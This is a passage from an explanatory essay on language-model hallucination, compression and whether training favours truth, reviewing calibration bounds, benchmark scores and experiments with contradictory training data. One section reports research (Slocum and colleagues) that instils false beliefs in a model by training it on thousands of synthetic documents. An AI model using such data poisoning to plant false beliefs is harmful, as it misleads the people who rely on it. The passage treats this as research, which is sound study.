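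In this account, a network recalls a concept when its signal is stronger than the interference. More training text about a concept strengthens the signal, and more parameters reduce the interference. Recall depends on the ratio of signal to interference, and taking the logarithm of that ratio turns multiplication into addition, so log P and log S appear in the formula as a sum. The researchers chose the S-shaped curve because quality has to stay between 0 and 1, not because the curve follows from this account.

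The researchers warn that their data are consistent with this explanation but also with others. The explanation assumes three separate power laws, for how the signal grows with frequency, how the usable dimensions grow with parameters, and how a fact's frequency grows with the number of works on its topic, but the scores reflect only their combined effect. A larger model would also make up for a fact's rarity if recall were limited by capacity or by forgetting between exposures. The researchers had no access to the models' training text and did not vary it, so the controlled experiments remain better evidence of cause and effect.

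### Facts that appear only once

Even a model with unlimited capacity can't know an arbitrary fact that its training text doesn't contain. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) calculated how often a model must make up such facts, even if its training text contains no errors. Their argument applies to calibrated models, which roughly means that the statements a model produces with a given probability occur in real text with that same probability on average.

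Suppose the training text contains 100 million statements of people's birthdays, and 20 million of them concern someone whose birthday appears nowhere else in the text. If we set aside one statement at random, there is a 20% chance that the rest of the text doesn't contain that person's birthday. A new statement from the same source is much like the one set aside, so the chance that it gives an unseen birthday is also about 20%. This method of estimating what is missing from a sample goes back to Alan Turing.

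A good predictor has to allow for these new statements, because each one would take a very large number of bits to record if the model gave it almost no probability. A calibrated model therefore puts about 20% of its probability on birthdays it has never seen. It can't tell which of the 365 possible dates is right for each person. When it generates birthday statements from its own probabilities, about 20% of them will therefore concern unseen birthdays, and nearly all of those will be false. The model produces these falsehoods because it is trained to shorten the code, even though every statement in the training text is true.

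Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the result to models that receive questions and can answer "I don't know". For arbitrary facts, with at least 99% probability,

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where N is the number of training examples and s is the share of them whose question appears exactly once with an answer. E is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, and δ measures how far the model is from being calibrated. Training usually makes δ small, because a model that is off in this way could lower its loss just by rescaling its probabilities.

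In the birthday example, s = 0.2, E = 364 and N = 100 million. With δ = 0, the error rate is at least 0.2 − 0.0055 − 0.0146, or about 18%. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated model has an error rate of at most about 20.1%, so this lower bound could not be much higher. With only 10,000 training examples, the third term would be 0.9, making the lower bound negative and therefore useless.

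The floor depends on false possibilities greatly outnumbering true ones. *Innovation* (2026), which derives further bounds of this kind, notes that one version of Kalai and Vempala's result gives no meaningful bound when the training set is too large relative to the number of unseen statements. The floor also applies only to arbitrary facts, not to those that a general rule predicts.

There is also no minimum error rate for facts that appear several times. Kalai and Vempala give the example of scholarly references, few of which appear only once because authors and indexes repeat them so often. They suggest limited capacity as one reason why models still invent references. If they are right, most of the fabrications that Smith and colleagues found are avoidable in principle, because the information was probably in the training text and the models had not retained it.

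### The escape by abstaining

A program that looked up birthdays in a database and answered "I don't know" about everyone not listed would never give a false date. But it would predict text badly, because people who write about someone's birthday usually give a date. The floor therefore applies to base models, which have had only the initial training on text. Developers can get below it by further training the model to abstain.

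Kalai and colleagues think that such training often falls short because of how developers grade their models. Most of the well-known benchmarks they examined give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can only raise the score. They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each error. With t = 0.9, each error loses 9 points. If a model is 80% sure, its expected score from answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1, so it does better to abstain and score zero.

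### Right and wrong answers in 2026

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) deducts one point for each error, which corresponds to t = 0.5. It has 6,000 questions that only an expert would be likely to answer, on subjects such as law, health and software. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. The models have no tools and are told to answer only if confident.

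The main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so subtracting it from the accuracy gives the percentage of wrong answers. The researchers also report a "hallucination rate", which is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model did not get right. This rate can be high even for a model that makes few errors overall.

When the test launched in November 2025, Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the highest accuracy, at 39%. Artificial Analysis, which runs the test, later measured around 55% for Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and then 67% for Claude Fable 5.1 on the same version. In October 2026 it released *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which leaves out the questions that had become too easy. The table shows percentages of all questions, with the wrong answers calculated from the published scores. The rest are partly right or unanswered.

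| Model | Version | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 1 | 39% | 49% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 1 | 36% | 31% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1 | 56% | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 55% | 22% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 | 67% | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.1 | 68% | 22% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1.1 | 59% | 5% |

The best accuracy on the original questions rose by 28 percentage points in less than a year. Leaked questions probably don't explain the high scores on the new version, because models score about the same on the questions Artificial Analysis has published as on those it keeps private.

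Models that recall more facts don't always give fewer wrong answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro knew no more than Gemini 3 Pro but gave little more than half as many wrong answers. Gemini 4 Carbon knows less than Claude Fable 5.1 but is wrong far less often. GPT-5.5 got 57% of questions right on the original version, according to Artificial Analysis, but was still wrong on about 37%. Whether a model abstains when it doesn't know seems largely separate from how much it knows, as one would expect if abstaining comes from further training.

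On a set of hard questions that Anthropic uses internally, Claude Mythos Preview answered 60.1% correctly and expressed uncertainty on 12.9%, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a web version of part of Anthropic's report on the model. The remaining 27% or so were wrong. Its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, answered 41% correctly.

These percentages don't measure the share of all rare facts that a model knows. Jackson and colleagues tested their questions on existing models and adjusted the set to make it difficult enough, so the scores partly reflect that choice. They also didn't count how many documents contain each answer, and an expert fact that is obscure to most people may still appear in hundreds of manuals.

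### Fabrications and imitated errors

A wrong answer on these tests can be a fabrication, where the model lacks the fact and produces something plausible instead, or an imitated error, a falsehood that people wrote and the model learned. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, requesting an answer only if it knew, and it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. His birthday is in the autumn. These dates are probably fabrications, because the model is unlikely to have learned all three from web pages. But if most pages about a bridge give the same wrong opening year, a model that repeats that year is imitating an error, and has learned exactly what its training text contained.

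A model may fabricate a date because the date never appeared in its training text or because it failed to store the roughly 15 bits needed to encode it. Fabrication occurs even when all the training text is true, as in Kalai and Vempala's proof. A model that repeats a false date from its training text has stored the bits for that date successfully, so this error could occur even in a model with unlimited capacity that had seen every fact a thousand times. More capacity or more exposures can fix a fabrication but may only reinforce an imitated error.

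The benchmarks mark both kinds of answer wrong, so the scores don't show how many of Claude Fable 5.1's wrong answers are of each kind. Low recall of rare facts is therefore weak evidence against the compression argument, which doesn't predict that a model will know arbitrary facts. Rising recall is equally weak evidence for it, because a model can store more true facts and more common mistakes at the same time. To test whether a model favours the truth, one has to ask it about matters on which its training texts disagree.

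Asking the same question several times helps to distinguish fabricated answers, which tend to vary, from imitated ones, which tend to agree. The test isn't conclusive, because a model that always picks its most probable answer will repeat a fabrication word for word, and fabrications can also follow patterns, as with the many authors called Smith that Qwen invented. A more direct test is to search the training text for the wrong answer, as Kandpal and colleagues searched for the right one. Someone still has to read the documents, though. If a model claimed that Dante was born in Ravenna, a search would find plenty of pages that mention both Dante and Ravenna, because he died there.

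## When training texts contradict each other, does the model come to favour the true answer?

Nobody knows how many web pages support each side of a typical disagreement, so a model's answer to a disputed question reveals little about how training dealt with the conflict. An experimenter can control those numbers by training a network on texts that answer the same question correctly and incorrectly a known number of times. Krestnikov did this in more than 500 training runs, which he describes in a single-author preprint that has changed a good deal since it first appeared.

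The first version, from March 2026, reported that models preferred correct answers when the errors were random, and that this preference rose from 65% to 85% as the models grew. The preference disappeared when the errors followed one consistent rule, but mostly returned when a second false rule competed with the first. Wikipedia text seemed to show the same pattern. To explain these results, Krestnikov proposed a "Compression–Consistency Principle", under which training favours whichever answers compress best, whether or not they are true.

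He later found that his main measure had exaggerated the preference, though a smaller effect remains. In the current version, he withdraws the claims that failed his checks and offers compression only as a possible interpretation.

### Problems with two solutions

The training texts are short mathematics problems with step-by-step solutions, covering arithmetic, factoring, equations and differentiation. In the main set, each of 5,000 problems appears once with a correct solution and once with a false one. Both solutions have the same format, and nothing indicates which one is correct.

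Multiplying out 2(x + 3) correctly gives 2x + 6. A random error might give 2x + 5, and the next problem would contain an unrelated error. For coherent errors, Krestnikov used a false rule for each type of problem. One rule subtracts 1 inside the bracket before multiplying, so 2(x + 3) becomes 2x + 4 and 5(x + 7) becomes 5x + 30.

The models are transformers trained from scratch, most of them on text split into single characters. The four main sizes have 3.5, 12, 26 and 86 million parameters, and further runs use models with up to 3.08 billion. Training on the main set lasted 5,000 steps, which covered each solution about twenty times.

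### Why comparing pairs flatters the model

The March version relied on pair accuracy. For each problem, Krestnikov compared the probabilities the model assigned to the correct solution and to one false solution. Pair accuracy is the percentage of problems where the correct solution had the higher probability. He treated 50% as the score of a model with no preference.

That is right for coherent errors but not for random ones. Suppose a problem has N = 8 equally likely random errors, and half of the training solutions are wrong. A model that only matches frequencies gives the correct solution a probability of 0.5 and each error a probability of 0.5/8 = 0.0625. The correct solution is eight times as probable as any single error, so it ranks higher in every pair and the model's pair accuracy is 100%. Yet a solution drawn at random from the model is wrong half the time.

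The remedy is to add up the probabilities of all the errors before comparing:

share of truth = P(correct) / [P(correct) + P(error 1) + … + P(error N)]

In the example, this is 0.5 / (0.5 + 8 × 0.0625) = 50%. Krestnikov's own program had generated the errors, so he could list every false solution it might have produced for a problem and calculate this value. When correct and false solutions are equally common, the neutral value is 50% however many errors are possible. A coherent rule produces only one false solution per problem, so pair accuracy also has a neutral value of 50% in that case and remains usable.

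### Random errors lose some ground

These results are for random errors on the main set. For the three smaller sizes, the pair accuracy is the share of truth plus the gap that Krestnikov reports between the two measures.

| Parameters | Pair accuracy | Share of truth |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7% | 18.6% |
| 12 million | 84.1% | 31.6% |
| 26 million | 89.2% | 44.1% |
| 86 million | 87.4% | 59.0% |

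At 86 million parameters, the model gives the correct solution 59.0% of the probability, 9 points more than the 50% that would match its frequency. Judging by pair accuracy, the excess would have appeared to be 37 points.

The low shares in the first three rows do not mean that small models favour falsehood, because a weak model spreads probability over many strings, including false solutions that were not in its training data. Suppose a model trained only on correct solutions gives the right one a probability of 0.4 and each of eight wrong ones 0.05. The wrong ones also add up to 0.4, so the share of truth is 50%. Krestnikov describes this as a leak that lowers the measure by an amount that also depends on the network's architecture. The leak is smaller in larger models, so much of the rise from 18.6% to 59.0% may reflect better mathematics and not a growing preference for truth. The 59.0%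 may itself be somewhat too low.

The measured share of truth could also be too high because it leaves out any false solution that the error program could not have produced. A model might learn that half of all solutions are wrong but learn only roughly what the wrong ones look like. It would then assign some probability to errors that the measure excludes, and the measured share would rise above 50% even if the model gave the correct solution a probability of only 50%.

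A second set of texts, in which no problem has both correct and false solutions, gives the result some support. In this set, the share of truth exceeds the neutral value for models with at least 12 million parameters. Krestnikov considers the effect established only at 86 million parameters, where it appears in both sets.

The evidence from larger models is more limited. The models with 1.12 to 3.08 billion parameters processed less than half of their training texts. A 490-million-parameter model was trained on educational web pages mixed with mathematics problems, which is closer to how developers train real language models. But Krestnikov measured only its pair accuracy and treats the result as descriptive.

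He also had the 86-million-parameter models write out solutions themselves. Those trained with random errors solved 79.5% of the differentiation problems, against 56.5% for those trained with coherent errors. They also did better at factoring (70.4% against 38.3%) and equations (61.0% against 45.7%). The models trained with random errors got none of the multi-step arithmetic right, because it requires carrying digits accurately over a long calculation.

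The difference between the two kinds of training is large here, and at smaller sizes only written solutions separate them. But frequency matching could produce this difference without any preference for truth. If a model writes the solution it considers most probable, it will choose a correct solution with a probability of 0.5 over eight scattered errors with a probability of 0.0625 each, whereas a single coherent error with a probability of 0.5 would tie with the correct solution. Users still get more correct answers when the errors are scattered.

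### A false rule holds its ground

The models showed no consistent preference for the truth over coherent errors at any size. In the original runs, pair accuracy was 43.5% at 3.5 million parameters, 44.5% at 12 million, 45.8% at 26 million and 51.0% at 86 million.

Solution length explains most of the values below 50%. The false solutions are about half a character shorter on average, and a shorter string tends to have a higher probability because the model has fewer characters to predict. When Krestnikov used only problems whose two solutions have the same length, the share of truth was 46.7% to 49.3% on the main set and 49.3% to 49.9% on the second. Splitting the text into pieces of words instead of characters also brought the smallest model close to 50%, at 49.3%.

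Models favoured the true answer more often when each solution in the text was followed by a step that checked it. After solving an equation, for example, the text substitutes the answer back into it. A correct solution leaves a remainder of zero, while the false rule leaves a remainder that depends on the numbers in the problem. Pair accuracy for the smallest model was 70.9% with these checks and 44.3% when Krestnikov removed them.

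The gain depended on how clearly the check exposed the mistake. When the check reversed a chain of arithmetic step by step, pair accuracy reached 95.8%, because reversing a false multiplication usually leaves a fraction. For predictions from the tangent to a curve, it was only 34.8%. The tangent is an approximation, so even a correct solution misses slightly, which hides the error caused by the false rule. Larger models had lower pair accuracy on the checked problems (64.2% at 12 million parameters and 60.5% at 86 million), but Krestnikov advises against treating this as a trend because he never measured the summed share there.

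This is a small example of the strongest case for a truthful world model, where the true account helps to predict text on connected questions. A model that follows the correct rule can predict zero each time, while one that follows the false rule has to predict a hard-to-predict remainder. However, the benefit did not carry over to problems without a check, where the same small models had a pair accuracy of 43.3%. They had learned that checked text is easier to predict when the solution is correct, but this does not make correct solutions more likely in text without checks.

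A check can also fail if the false rule is wrong in a regular way. An earlier version of the preprint describes texts in which the false rule gives 10 × 5 as 40 and somebody then counts 50 objects. The rule multiplies by one less than it should, so its result is always too low by the first number, here 10. A model can learn this discrepancy as one more rule, and pair accuracy stayed at about 49%. It was 48.2% when the texts gave a different excuse for each discrepancy, such as 5 being a prime number.

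Krestnikov also added correct problems from other areas of mathematics to texts with coherent errors. When these problems made up 25% of the mixture, the smallest model's pair accuracy on derivatives rose from 35% to 56%. Accuracy fell when they made up half, so this is weak evidence that knowledge of one area protects against a false rule in another.

### Two tests that the compression account failed

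The contrast between random errors and errors that follow a coherent false rule fits the compression account, but the two kinds differ in more than description length. Krestnikov therefore tried to change the description length of the falsehoods in other ways.

First he increased the number of false rules, picking one at random for each problem. By the idealised accounting, this makes the errors longer to describe, so the truth should gain as rules are added. In the March version it seemed to:

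| False rules | Pair accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 46.6% |
| 2 | 77.6% |
| 3 | 82.8% |
| 5 | 84.8% |
| 10 | 88.3% |

A model that only matches frequencies would also produce the jump between one false rule and two, which was the most striking result of that version. With one false rule, the true and false answers each have a probability of 0.5. With two, the true answer still has 0.5 but each false answer has only 0.25, so the true answer is more probable in every comparison. With ten, each false answer has 0.05. Adding up the probabilities of all the false answers removes this advantage, and on that measure the true answer did not gain as the compression account had predicted. Krestnikov withdrew the claim and now presents the experiment as a negative control.

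In the other test, he kept a single false rule but made it longer to state. Each problem then has just one false answer, which avoids the difficulty with pair accuracy. Lengthening the rule did not favour the truth, although it should have, because a longer rule takes more bits.

The second failure damages the compression account less than it seems to, because a rule's length matters little when the rule covers many problems. If the false rule is 100 bits longer than the true one, the difference over 5,000 problems is only 0.02 bits per problem. Once a network has learned a long rule, it predicts the answers as well as it would with a short one. The test therefore does not show whether networks learn short rules sooner, but it also failed to produce a result that would have distinguished the compression account from simpler explanations.

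### Rules that the model can learn to choose between

Another control again uses several false rules but changes how one is chosen for each problem. If the choice is random, a model cannot predict which false answer will appear. In this control, the choice follows a pattern that the model can learn from the problem. Krestnikov calls this a "learnable selector". For example, one false rule might apply whenever the first number is even and another whenever it is odd. A model that has learned the pattern can predict the false answer to each problem.

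At 474 million parameters, the share of truth was 54.9% when the choice was unpredictable and 43.4% when it was learnable. Both figures are summed shares, so the arithmetic behind the March version's mistaken conclusion cannot explain the difference.

The result can be read as support for the compression account. A short rule determines which false rule applies to each problem, so the errors can be described more briefly than with a long record of those choices. The truth then loses its advantage, as the account predicts.

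But the network may be responding to how predictable each false answer is, rather than to the total length of a description. A learnable choice between false rules makes each false answer easier to predict. This simpler explanation also fits the two failed tests. Adding more rules or lengthening one changes the total description, but a longer rule is just as predictable once learned, and a random choice between two rules is already unpredictable.

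Neither reading explains why the share fell to 43.4%. If the false answers had only become as predictable as the true ones, the share should have settled near 50%. Krestnikov has not found the cause. He also points out that the two sets of texts were not matched, so they may differ in something besides the predictability of the choice. The control is therefore not conclusive, though it is the most suggestive evidence in the preprint that predictability matters.

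### When errors are the majority

The truth is often in the minority, so it matters whether the excess persists when errors outnumber correct solutions. Krestnikov trained the 86-million-parameter model with one, two or four random errors for each correct solution. The neutral value falls as errors are added because a smaller share of the solutions is correct, only a fifth when there are four errors for each correct solution.

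| Errors per correct solution | Neutral value | Share of truth | Excess | Pair accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 56.3% | 6.3 points | 88.7% |
| 2 | 33.3% | 44.9% | 11.6 points | 79.4% |
| 4 | 20.0% | 36.1% | 16.1 points | 76.3% |

The share in the first row is lower than the 59.0% reported earlier because this comparison includes problems whose solutions coincide with those of other problems. Excluding them would have left no problems with two or more errors. Among problems whose correct and false solutions are the same length, the excess is 7.3, 7.6 and 11.4 points.

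So the excess does not shrink as the number of errors grows, at least over this range, and with four errors the correct solution gets nearly twice the probability its frequency would give it. But false solutions still get almost 64% of the probability. The pair accuracy of 76.3% in the last row obscures this, because it suggests that the model mostly favours the correct solution.

When the false solutions share a coherent error, the model follows the majority. The smallest model preferred the false solution in 53% of pairs when true and false solutions were equally common. This rose to 72% when 60% of the solutions were false, to 85% at 70%, and to 90% at 80%. A pair counts towards these figures if the model gave the false solution a higher probability, by any margin. A model that matched the training frequencies perfectly would therefore reach 100% as soon as false solutions were in the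 majority, so the 28% of pairs in which the smallest model still preferred the true solution when 60% were false are not evidence that it favours the truth. They probably reflect how imprecisely a small model estimates probabilities.

### Swapped names in Wikipedia

Mathematics has an unusually clear boundary between right and wrong, so Krestnikov also trained models on 20,000 Wikipedia paragraphs, half of them with altered names. In the random version, he replaced each name with another of the same type, so "Paris" might become "Kumamoto" in one place and something else in another. In the coherent version, he used the same replacement throughout, so every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". He then compared original and altered versions of 2,000 paragraphs that were not in the training data.

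With random substitution, pair accuracy was 69.5% to 71.5%, depending on model size. These scores don't show whether the models prefer the truth, although the March version took them as evidence that the preference for truth extends to real text. Each name could have been replaced by any of a very large number of names, so each false version has a tiny probability, and a model that matched frequencies perfectly would score close to 100%.

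Adding up the probabilities of all the false versions did not help either. Krestnikov tried this on paragraphs with a single name, which had an average of 2,764 possible replacements. To check the measure, he applied it to models trained only on unaltered paragraphs. They should have scored nearly 100%, but they scored between 1.7% and 5.6%. The scores were so low because the models leaked a little probability to each of thousands of wrong names, and the total was far more than the probability they gave to the right one.

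Only the coherent half can be interpreted, because each paragraph has just one false version. Pair accuracy there was 48.7% for the smallest model and 45.9% for the largest, so the models showed no preference for the real France over the substitute. On single-name paragraphs with versions of equal length, the share of truth averaged 52.4%, with a spread of 4 points between runs. Models trained on unaltered text scored about 70% on the same paragraphs, so the measure could detect a clear preference, although the comparison used only 25 paragraphs.

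The experiment shows that true names can have no advantage over a consistent set of false ones when both are equally common. In real text, a writer who believed that Paris was in Japan would soon contradict maps and other people's accounts of train journeys and holidays. The experiment also changed the connected facts to match the false names, so nothing contradicted them.

### Earlier work on wrong labels

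Rolnick, Veit and colleagues had already studied a similar question in image recognition in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017). They trained networks to recognise handwritten digits after adding 100 randomly labelled images for every correctly labelled one, and the best network still identified more than 90% of new digits.

Even with 100 random labels for every correct one, the truth was still the most common answer. A random label is right a tenth of the time, so each set of 101 labels contains about 11 correct ones and 10 for each of the nine wrong digits. A network that learned these frequencies and gave the most frequent answer would be right every time, without any special ability to find the truth among errors. Rolnick and colleagues think that wrong labels pointing in different directions roughly cancel out during training, leaving a small signal from the correct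 ones. The network needs enough data to pick up that signal. With 10 random labels per correct one, it took about 2,000 correct labels to reach 90% accuracy, and with 50 it took about 10,000.

They also made the errors less random by favouring particular wrong digits. The networks still performed well as long as the correct label was at least slightly more likely than any other, but accuracy dropped when the most common error became about as likely as the correct label. Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022) reached a consistent theoretical result in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*. They proved that with K classes and evenly spread errors, certain networks can approach the best possible accuracy, given enough data, if fewer than (K − 1)/K of the labels are wrong. With ten digits the limit is 90%, where the correct label is no more common than each wrong one.

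Accuracy in these studies depends only on which answer ranks first, so, like pair accuracy, it favours the true answer when the false answers are split. Krestnikov meant to contrast his work with this literature, but his pair results have much the same explanation. Unlike these accuracy measures, the summed share can detect a preference beyond the one that frequency produces.

### What remains of the compression argument

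Frequency matching gives the shortest code, so an ideal compressor would score 50% against both kinds of error. The network scores 9 points above that against random errors, so something about the network or its training must make it depart from the shortest code.

Limited capacity is an unlikely cause. Recording one of eight possible errors takes 3 bits, so 5,000 of them take 15,000 bits, and even the smallest network could hold millions at the rates that Allen-Zhu and Li measured. More plausibly, a network learns the correct rule sooner or more accurately than the scattered errors, because every correct solution reinforces the rule. That would fit the earlier experiments on memorising and generalising, where the speed of learning helped determine which solution a network adopted. It would still be unclear how much of the excess would persist with longer training.

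The results still support a claim about predictability. When falsehoods are unpredictable, the model favours the truth somewhat more than it would just because the falsehoods are split among different wrong answers. It shows no such preference when it can predict the falsehood from the question, and it favours that falsehood once it is in the majority. Krestnikov did not show that description length itself makes a difference, because the two tests that varied it directly failed and the learnable selector also changed predictability.

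The effect is also modest, and it comes from small models working on school mathematics. In practice, the spread of errors over different wrong answers matters more than the extra 9 points, because it makes the true answer the most probable one even for a model with no preference. A popular misconception that follows from one simple mistake produces consistent wrong answers that are easy to predict. Training on it pushes a model towards the truth only if the truth is more common, or if other parts of the text make the mistake harder to predict, as the checks did.

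## What happens on niche topics, where texts are few and some are wrong?

Training favors a true answer over scattered errors, and it can favor the true answer over a coherent error when other parts of the text make that error harder to predict. A topic with only a few texts may lack both protections. Suppose a village's railway station opened in 1851, and three web pages give the year. One gives 1851. Another gives 1815 because its writer swapped two digits, and the third copied that mistake.

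With 128 possible years, recording each page's year separately takes 3 × 7 = 21 bits. Storing 1815 once takes 7 bits, marking the pages that use it takes about 2.8, and recording the remaining page's year takes another 7, for a total of 16.8. Storing 1851 instead takes 7 + 2.8 + 14 = 23.8 bits, more than recording each year separately. The shortest description therefore stores 1815, the copied mistake. A model that matches frequencies gives the mistake a probability of 2/3, and if it always picks its most probable answer, it is wrong every time.

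### Why errors don't cancel out

Suppose each writer independently has a 60% chance of getting the year right and otherwise gives one of eight equally likely wrong years. Among 300 pages, about 180 have the right year and about 15 have each wrong one, so the right year is the most common. If there are only three pages, a wrong year is more common than the right one about 10% of the time, and the right year ties with two different wrong ones about another 25% of the time.

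Copying makes this much worse. If one of the three writers copies another, a wrong year is the most common answer 40% of the time, the same as if there were only one page. Three hundred copies of one page would be no more reliable than the original. Additional pages help only if their writers found out the year for themselves, and on a niche topic only one writer may have done so.

The topic is also too small to support a rule of its own. Three pages about a station might answer five or six different questions, far fewer than the 46 or so contexts at which a local model broke even in the patchwork example. No other text depends on when the station opened, so nothing else exposes the mistake. (Real models recall few facts that appear in only a handful of documents, so many would store neither year and fabricate one.)

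Any help must therefore come from knowledge the model has learned from other texts. A general account of railways, or a way of recognising careless writers, saves enough bits on other pages to justify storing it, regardless of how many it saves on the pages about the station.

### Knowledge that makes a false claim implausible

The first public steam railway opened a decade after 1815, so a model that has learned some railway history might give 1815 a probability of only 1/4,096. Recording it would then take 12 bits instead of 7, and recording the three years separately would take 12 + 12 + 7 = 31 bits. Storing 1815 still shortens the total, to 12 + 2.8 + 7 = 21.8 bits. General knowledge adds 5 bits to the storage of the mistake, but only once, however many pages repeat it. On this accounting, a general model should learn an implausible claim more slowly but still learn it eventually if enough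 pages repeat it.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested how well training instills false claims that fit or clash with what a model has already learned. For each of 24 false claims, they used a language model to write 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that treated the claim as true. They then trained Llama 3.3 70B further on these documents and an equal number of ordinary web pages.

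The claims fell into four groups. The most blatant contradicted basic knowledge, for example that gravity follows an inverse cube law. Subtler ones were technical, for example that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air. The third group gave false outcomes for recent events covered in the original training text, and the fourth was about events after that text ended.

The researchers also tested whether the model applied a claim rather than just repeating it. For instance, after training it on the claim that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, they asked it to write code for a smart oven and to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. They also had another model argue against the claim over four turns of debate. Most of the plausible claims held up in all of these tests, but the blatantly false ones were fragile. The model trained on the false law of gravity used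 it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

False claims took hold better when they were more plausible to begin with. Slocum and colleagues measured plausibility by the probability that the original model gave to the false option in multiple-choice questions, and this accounted for nearly 60% of the variation between claims on most tests. Claims typically began to take hold with between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens, and blatantly false ones kept taking hold more strongly as documents were added. These results fit the prediction that general knowledge makes a false claim harder to learn, but they don't fit the bit count, which implies that a few copies should be enough. As in the experiments on memorising, the speed of learning seems to matter as well as description length.

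The events after the end of the training text are the closest match to a niche topic with only false sources, because the model had learned nothing that contradicted false claims about them. In a further experiment, the researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true claims into a smaller model and trained a simple classifier to tell true from false using the model's internal activity. They always tested the classifier on a subject it had not been trained on. It detected most of the implanted falsehoods but classified the most plausible ones as true, including all of those about later events and three of the five about earlier events.

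A model that comes to believe one false claim does not necessarily become more likely to believe others. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained copies of the small model Qwen3-8B on one false claim each, then measured how strongly words such as "false" and "wrong" showed up in their internal activity. These words still showed up when a model processed other false claims, but not when it processed the one it had been trained on. However, the training also made the models worse at telling real places and things from invented ones.

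In all these experiments, researchers trained a finished model on many documents about one claim, with none arguing against it. Ordinary training would scatter the same documents among trillions of tokens, so the document counts don't carry over. The effect probably still depends on how plausible the claim is, though, and this limits how much a general model can help. Knowledge of railway history makes 1815 an unlikely date, but it wouldn't help if the copied mistake were 1861.

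### What a page's other statements reveal

A model can also use the rest of a page to estimate whether a claim on it is true, even when no other text covers that claim. Suppose 90% of pages come from careful writers, who get 95% of their statements right, and 10% from careless ones, who get half right. Without further information, the year a page gives for the station has about a 91% chance of being right. Now suppose the same page makes four statements about well-known subjects, and two are wrong. The chance that its writer is careless rises from 10% to about 75%, and the chance that the year is right falls to about 61%.

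In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) studied how a network might come to use such evidence. They started from the "truth co-occurrence hypothesis" that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. For example, a writer who says the moon landing was a hoax is more likely than others to add that the Earth is flat.

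As a check on real text, they used 2,913 news articles in which annotators had labelled more than 70,000 mentions of events. About 2.1% of the events were labelled certainly false. If these were spread at random, two events from the same article would both be false 0.044% of the time, but the actual figure was 0.09%, about twice that. I think this is weak evidence that false assertions cluster, because labels of this kind record whether the article presents an event as having happened. Many of the "false" events are therefore ones that the article correctly denies, such as a strike that was called off.

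The rest of their work uses artificial text in which the hypothesis is true by design. Each example has two subjects, each followed by an answer, such as "the capital of France", "Paris", "Churchill's nationality", "British". Both answers are right in a share ρ of the examples, and both are drawn at random from all the possible answers in the rest. A network that has memorised the right answers can check the first answer to work out whether the second will be right.

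With many possible answers, this check saves

H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂ (1 − ρ)

bits per example. At ρ = 0.9 the saving is 0.47 bits, which is what it took to record whether each sunset text was right. The network no longer has to pay for that information because the opening statement supplies it. The saving is largest, at 1 bit, when half the examples are false, and falls to 0.08 bits when only 1% are.

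### How the true/false signal arises

Ravfogel and colleagues worked out the mechanism in a network with a single layer, which adds up contributions from the words so far. Leaving aside the exact sizes, each subject comes to contribute its right answer minus itself, and each answer comes to contribute its own subject minus itself. After "France, Paris" the sum is

(Paris − France) + (France − Paris) = 0.

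After "France, Rome" it is

(Paris − France) + (Italy − Rome),

and nothing cancels. A true statement therefore leaves little behind in the network's activity, while a false one leaves a good deal.

The next operation, normalisation, rescales the activity to a fixed overall size. After a true statement there are few leftovers, so the signal for "British" makes up a large part of the rescaled activity and the network predicts it confidently. After a false statement, the leftovers make up more of the activity and the prediction is much less certain. In the simplest version of the network, "British" then scores no higher than "Paris", which is left over from the opening statement.

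Normalisation also makes true and false statements linearly separable, so a single weighted sum of the activity can tell them apart. Before this rescaling, true statements sit in the middle with false ones around them, and the researchers prove that no flat boundary can separate the two groups.

When they trained all parts of such a network, with ρ = 0.99 and 512 subjects, it memorised the answers long before it developed the true/false signal. Within about 1,000 training steps, it gave the right answer a probability close to 1, even when the opening statement was false. The signal appeared abruptly after about 7,500 steps, or roughly a million examples. At about the same time, the network began to lower the probability of the right answer after a false statement. It had to memorise the answers first because it checks statements against them. The signal took longer to appear when false examples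 were rarer, and it never appeared when there were none.

Larger, more standard networks trained on simple English sentences about real facts went through the same stages. Llama 3 8B also showed signs of the effect. Putting two false sentences before a factual statement, instead of two true ones, cut the probability of the correct answer by a factor of about 4.5. Shifting the model's internal activity in the direction that separates true from false statements tended to raise that probability, even after false sentences.

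The findings partly support and partly weaken the argument about truth. The network learned to separate true from false without labels, because doing so compresses the training text better. But "true" here means the most frequent answer in training, so a popular mistake would count as true. The network also uses this distinction to predict more false statements after false ones, just as the best prediction for a confused pupil's next homework answer is another wrong one.

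On a niche topic, the network has no memorised answer to check a claim against, so it can only check the page's claims about better-known subjects, as in the example of the careless writer. A page whose only mistake is about the station would pass this check. Also, Ravfogel and colleagues measured what a network predicts after a false statement, not whether it learns less from pages that contain one.

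### Personas, style and source labels

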